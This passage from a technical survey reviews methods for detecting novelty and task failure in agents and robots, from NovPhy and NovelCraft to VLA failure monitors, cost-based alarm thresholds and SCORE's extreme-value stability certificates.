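*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors whose only input is whether the agent passes each task. The tasks are levels of a research version of Angry Birds, in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot at pigs. Eight novelties, such as inverted gravity or a fan that blows objects sideways, appear in five physical situations, such as rolling or falling. Each trial has 1 to 40 normal tasks followed by 40 novel ones.

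For the three hand-programmed agents, the detector compares the pass rate over the last ten tasks with the agent's normal rate and reports a novelty if they differ by more than 1.5 standard deviations. Every novel task was designed to make the old solution fail, which should make a drop in the pass rate easy to notice. But Datalab, the best of the three at detection, noticed the novelty without an earlier false alarm in only about 45% of trials, with a delay of about eight tasks. Forty-seven people did so in 96% of trials, with a delay of 1.07 tasks.

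Small samples explain part of the gap. If an agent normally passes half its tasks, the number passed in ten has a standard deviation of 1.6. The alarm then goes off at two passes or fewer, or eight or more, which happens by chance in 11% of ten-task windows. If an agent almost always fails, the alarm tends to miss novelty instead, because the pass rate cannot fall much further. One agent that only shoots directly at pigs had the lowest detection rate for roughly this reason.

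The comparison also favours people. They could see the screen, where a pink pig or an upside-down world is obvious, while the detector received only pass or fail results. They had at most four normal tasks to raise a false alarm in, and the researchers asked them after every task whether they had noticed a novelty. On the other hand, Gamage and colleagues chose each agent's detector settings for the best detection score, so the agents' results are somewhat optimistic.

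People did not always need to notice a change to cope with it. In the simplest situation, an upward air current became stronger and people only had to adjust their aim slightly. Those who missed the change did as well as those who noticed it.

### Detection from images in Minecraft

*NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) records what an agent saw while gathering materials for a pogo stick in a modified version of Minecraft. Some episodes contained new objects, often small, partly hidden or at the edge of the picture. This makes it a more realistic test for a moving agent than most tests of unfamiliar images, which use one large object in the centre.

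The image detectors did poorly. Their best AUROC was 0.75, and at thresholds strict enough for 80% of alarms to be correct, none caught more than 3% of the images with new objects. The detector with the best AUROC was not the best at these thresholds.

A second test measured detection over whole episodes and used only changes that affected the game, such as a thief or fences around trees. One detector used images, and another used the previous five steps to predict the next values of the game's data, such as the agent's position. With thresholds that made 95% of alarms correct, the image detector caught 66% of altered episodes and the prediction detector caught 5%. Adding their scores raised the detection rate to 75%, with an average delay of about 13 images.

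The 95% figure depends heavily on the mix of episodes, and about 85% of the test episodes were altered. The combined detector also flagged 22% of normal episodes. If only one episode in 100 were altered, about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

NovelCraft provides evidence about detecting novelty from an agent's viewpoint, but not about how novelty affects an agent that acts on what it sees. The agent that made the recordings chose its actions based on the game's data and never used the images.

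### Monitors for learned robot policies

Many recent robots learn by imitating human demonstrations. Their monitors usually check whether the current attempt, or rollout, is failing, whether or not anything in the world has changed. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presented FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful attempts.

FAIL-Detect's most consistent score comes from a network that learns to transform familiar observations into standard Gaussian noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to end up far from the centre of that distribution, so the score is the squared distance from the centre. To set the alarm threshold, FAIL-Detect records how the score changes over time in a separate set of successful rollouts. It then sets a time-varying limit that a new successful rollout should stay below throughout with a chosen probability, such as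 95%. This form of conformal prediction limits false alarms but not missed failures.

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on a station with two Franka arms that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. Using the best score for each test, the average of the rates of detecting failures and accepting successful attempts was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. For example, a monitor that catches 80% of failures and stops 32% of successful attempts would score 74%.

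FAIL-Detect generally raised the alarm before a successful attempt would have finished. An earlier monitor, STAC, samples 256 possible plans at each step and measures how much they differ from the previous ones. It usually raised the alarm too late to be useful and took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for FAIL-Detect.

The researchers also changed the conditions on the real robots. They crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or used a green towel for a task in which the robot had seen only white and grey ones. With thresholds set under normal conditions, most scores flagged most rollouts, sometimes including nearly all the successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that those successes were often slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Thresholds set from successful attempts in the new conditions worked better, but an operator cannot collect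 such attempts before an unexpected change.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs robot movements. It is meant to attempt tasks it was not trained on, so a monitor that treats everything unfamiliar as a failure is too strict. *SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that instead learns from both successful and failed attempts. A small network reads the model's internal features and outputs a failure score, which the monitor compares with a time-varying threshold like the one in FAIL-Detect.

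In simulation, the better version of SAFE reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on tasks it had not trained on, compared with 0.74 for a score based on distances to stored features. On a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, no method exceeded 0.64 on unseen tasks, probably because the failures were more varied than in simulation. In the real-arm examples, SAFE raised the alarm after the arm had frozen or dropped the object, so it did not predict these failures.

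SAFE also raised more false alarms than intended on unseen tasks in three of five benchmarks. Its limit on false alarms depends on scores for new tasks being distributed like those for the calibration tasks.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals and needs no data from failed attempts. The first is the distance of the model's last-layer features from their average in the training data, with more weight on directions in which the training features vary little. The second is disagreement between successive plans. The model plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again. If the unused part of the old plan disagrees with the new one, the model may be failing. The score divides this disagreement by the speed of the movement, because a centimetre of disagreement matters more when the arm is placing a block than when it is crossing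 the table.

A single change of plan may be sensible, so the second score is a running average that gives only 10% of the weight to the newest disagreement. After a lasting change, the average takes seven plans to move halfway to its new level. The feature distance needs no smoothing and can react immediately. An alarm goes off if either score crosses its threshold.

Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLA models on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts per model and task. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

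| Task and model | Inconsistent plans | Unusual features | Either signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Using both signals is safer than using one when nobody knows how the robot will fail, but it can be clearly worse than using the better signal alone, as with the blocks. It can also add false alarms. If each signal stops 5% of successful attempts, the two together may stop up to 10%.

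None of these scores separates harmless novelty from harmful novelty in principle. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a second stage to do this. An anomaly detector flags unusual images, and a vision-language model then dismisses changes that do not threaten the task, such as a harmless change of scene. This is close to filtering out nuisance novelties, although the filter has to judge harm from what is visible in the images. Among still newer monitors, *ReAP* (2026) aims to predict the risk of a particular action, and *RoboMonitor* (2026) aims to reduce the number of labels needed for training.

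### Stopping, asking or adapting

After an alarm, a robot can stop, back up to an earlier point in the task, switch to a simpler controller, ask a person to take over, or try to adapt. Zollicoffer and colleagues recommend halting when continuing could be dangerous, so that an operator can decide how to retrain the agent.

Adapting works only if the agent can change the part that has stopped working. Gamage and colleagues told their learning agents exactly when each novelty began, so the agents did not have to detect it. When the novelty was a fan, an agent that kept its old policy passed 6% of the last 20 tasks, one that continued its ordinary training passed 21%, and one with a component for rapid adaptation passed 73%. With inverted gravity, the agent with the rapid-adaptation component passed only 1%, because all the agents still aimed with a planner that assumed normal gravity. People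 passed 92% of their last two tasks with inverted gravity.

Feeney and colleagues argue that the alarm threshold should depend on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let $F$ be the cost of responding unnecessarily, $M$ the cost of missing a failure and $p$ the probability that a failure is coming. If the response prevents the failure, it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

A robot arm at a table can usually stop safely. If an unnecessary stop takes a minute of someone's time and a missed failure takes 30 minutes to clean up, the arm should stop whenever $p$ exceeds about 3%. But an arm that completes 500 tasks a day with a 5% false alarm rate would stop unnecessarily about 25 times a day.

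For a car on a motorway, an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a crash. If such a stop does a third as much harm as a missed failure, the car should brake only when $p$ exceeds 25%. Slowing down a little does much less harm, so it makes sense at a lower probability. A car therefore needs several responses of increasing severity, and a safe place to pull over before it can stop completely. It also has less time to respond. At 30 metres per second, it travels more than 40 metres in the 1.45 seconds that STAC needed for one step, and a passenger who has not been watching can hardly take over that fast.

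Applying this rule requires a probability of failure, which most of these monitors do not provide.

### Extreme values and stable regions

The newer monitors rarely use extreme value theory, but it is still useful for checking controllers before deployment. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) uses it to estimate a region of attraction, the set of starting states from which a system returns to its resting point. For example, a balanced pole may recover from a tilt of 5 degrees but not 30.

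The standard approach looks for a Lyapunov function $V$, which resembles energy in that it is zero at rest and positive elsewhere. If $V$ decreases from every other state in a region bounded by one of its level curves, the system cannot leave the region and must return to rest. The task is therefore to show that the largest rate of change of $V$ in the region is negative. (A separate check covers the area right around the resting point, where the rate approaches zero.)

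SCORE searches for that largest rate with many random walks that tend to move uphill. It divides the results into blocks and fits a generalized extreme value distribution to each block's maximum. When the shape $\xi$ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit of $\mu - \sigma/\xi$, which SCORE uses to estimate the largest possible rate. With $\mu = -0.5$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\xi = -0.5$, the estimate is −0.3. SCORE accepts the region if an upper confidence limit for this value is also below zero and the fit passes a statistical check.

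This use of the theory is better founded than the Weibull fits in OpenMax or the WOW agent, because SCORE uses actual block maxima and Zanotta and colleagues prove that the limiting distribution has a finite endpoint. The proof assumes that the random walks have settled into their long-run distribution and that the highest rate occurs at isolated peaks, not along a ridge or plateau. Zanotta and colleagues call the result a conditional certificate because nobody can confirm the first assumption from a finite run without further analysis.

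On a standard two-dimensional problem, an exact method certified 95% of the true region, and SCORE certified 83% with the same Lyapunov function. SCORE also handled a 500-dimensional system within ten minutes, while none of the other methods got beyond 20 dimensions. But that system was linear, and one can determine its stability directly from the eigenvalues of its matrix, so the test shows SCORE's speed more than its usefulness.

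High dimensions also make the extrapolation sensitive to small errors in the fitted shape. According to the proof, an ordinary rounded peak in $N$ dimensions gives a shape of $-2/N$. The estimated end lies one $\sigma$ above $\mu$ in two dimensions but 250 $\sigma$ above it in 500 dimensions, where fitting a shape of −0.008 instead of the correct −0.004 would halve that distance.

SCORE also certifies only the equations it receives. If a joint wears out and friction rises, the certificate no longer applies to the robot, and a monitor that runs while the robot works is again needed to detect the change.
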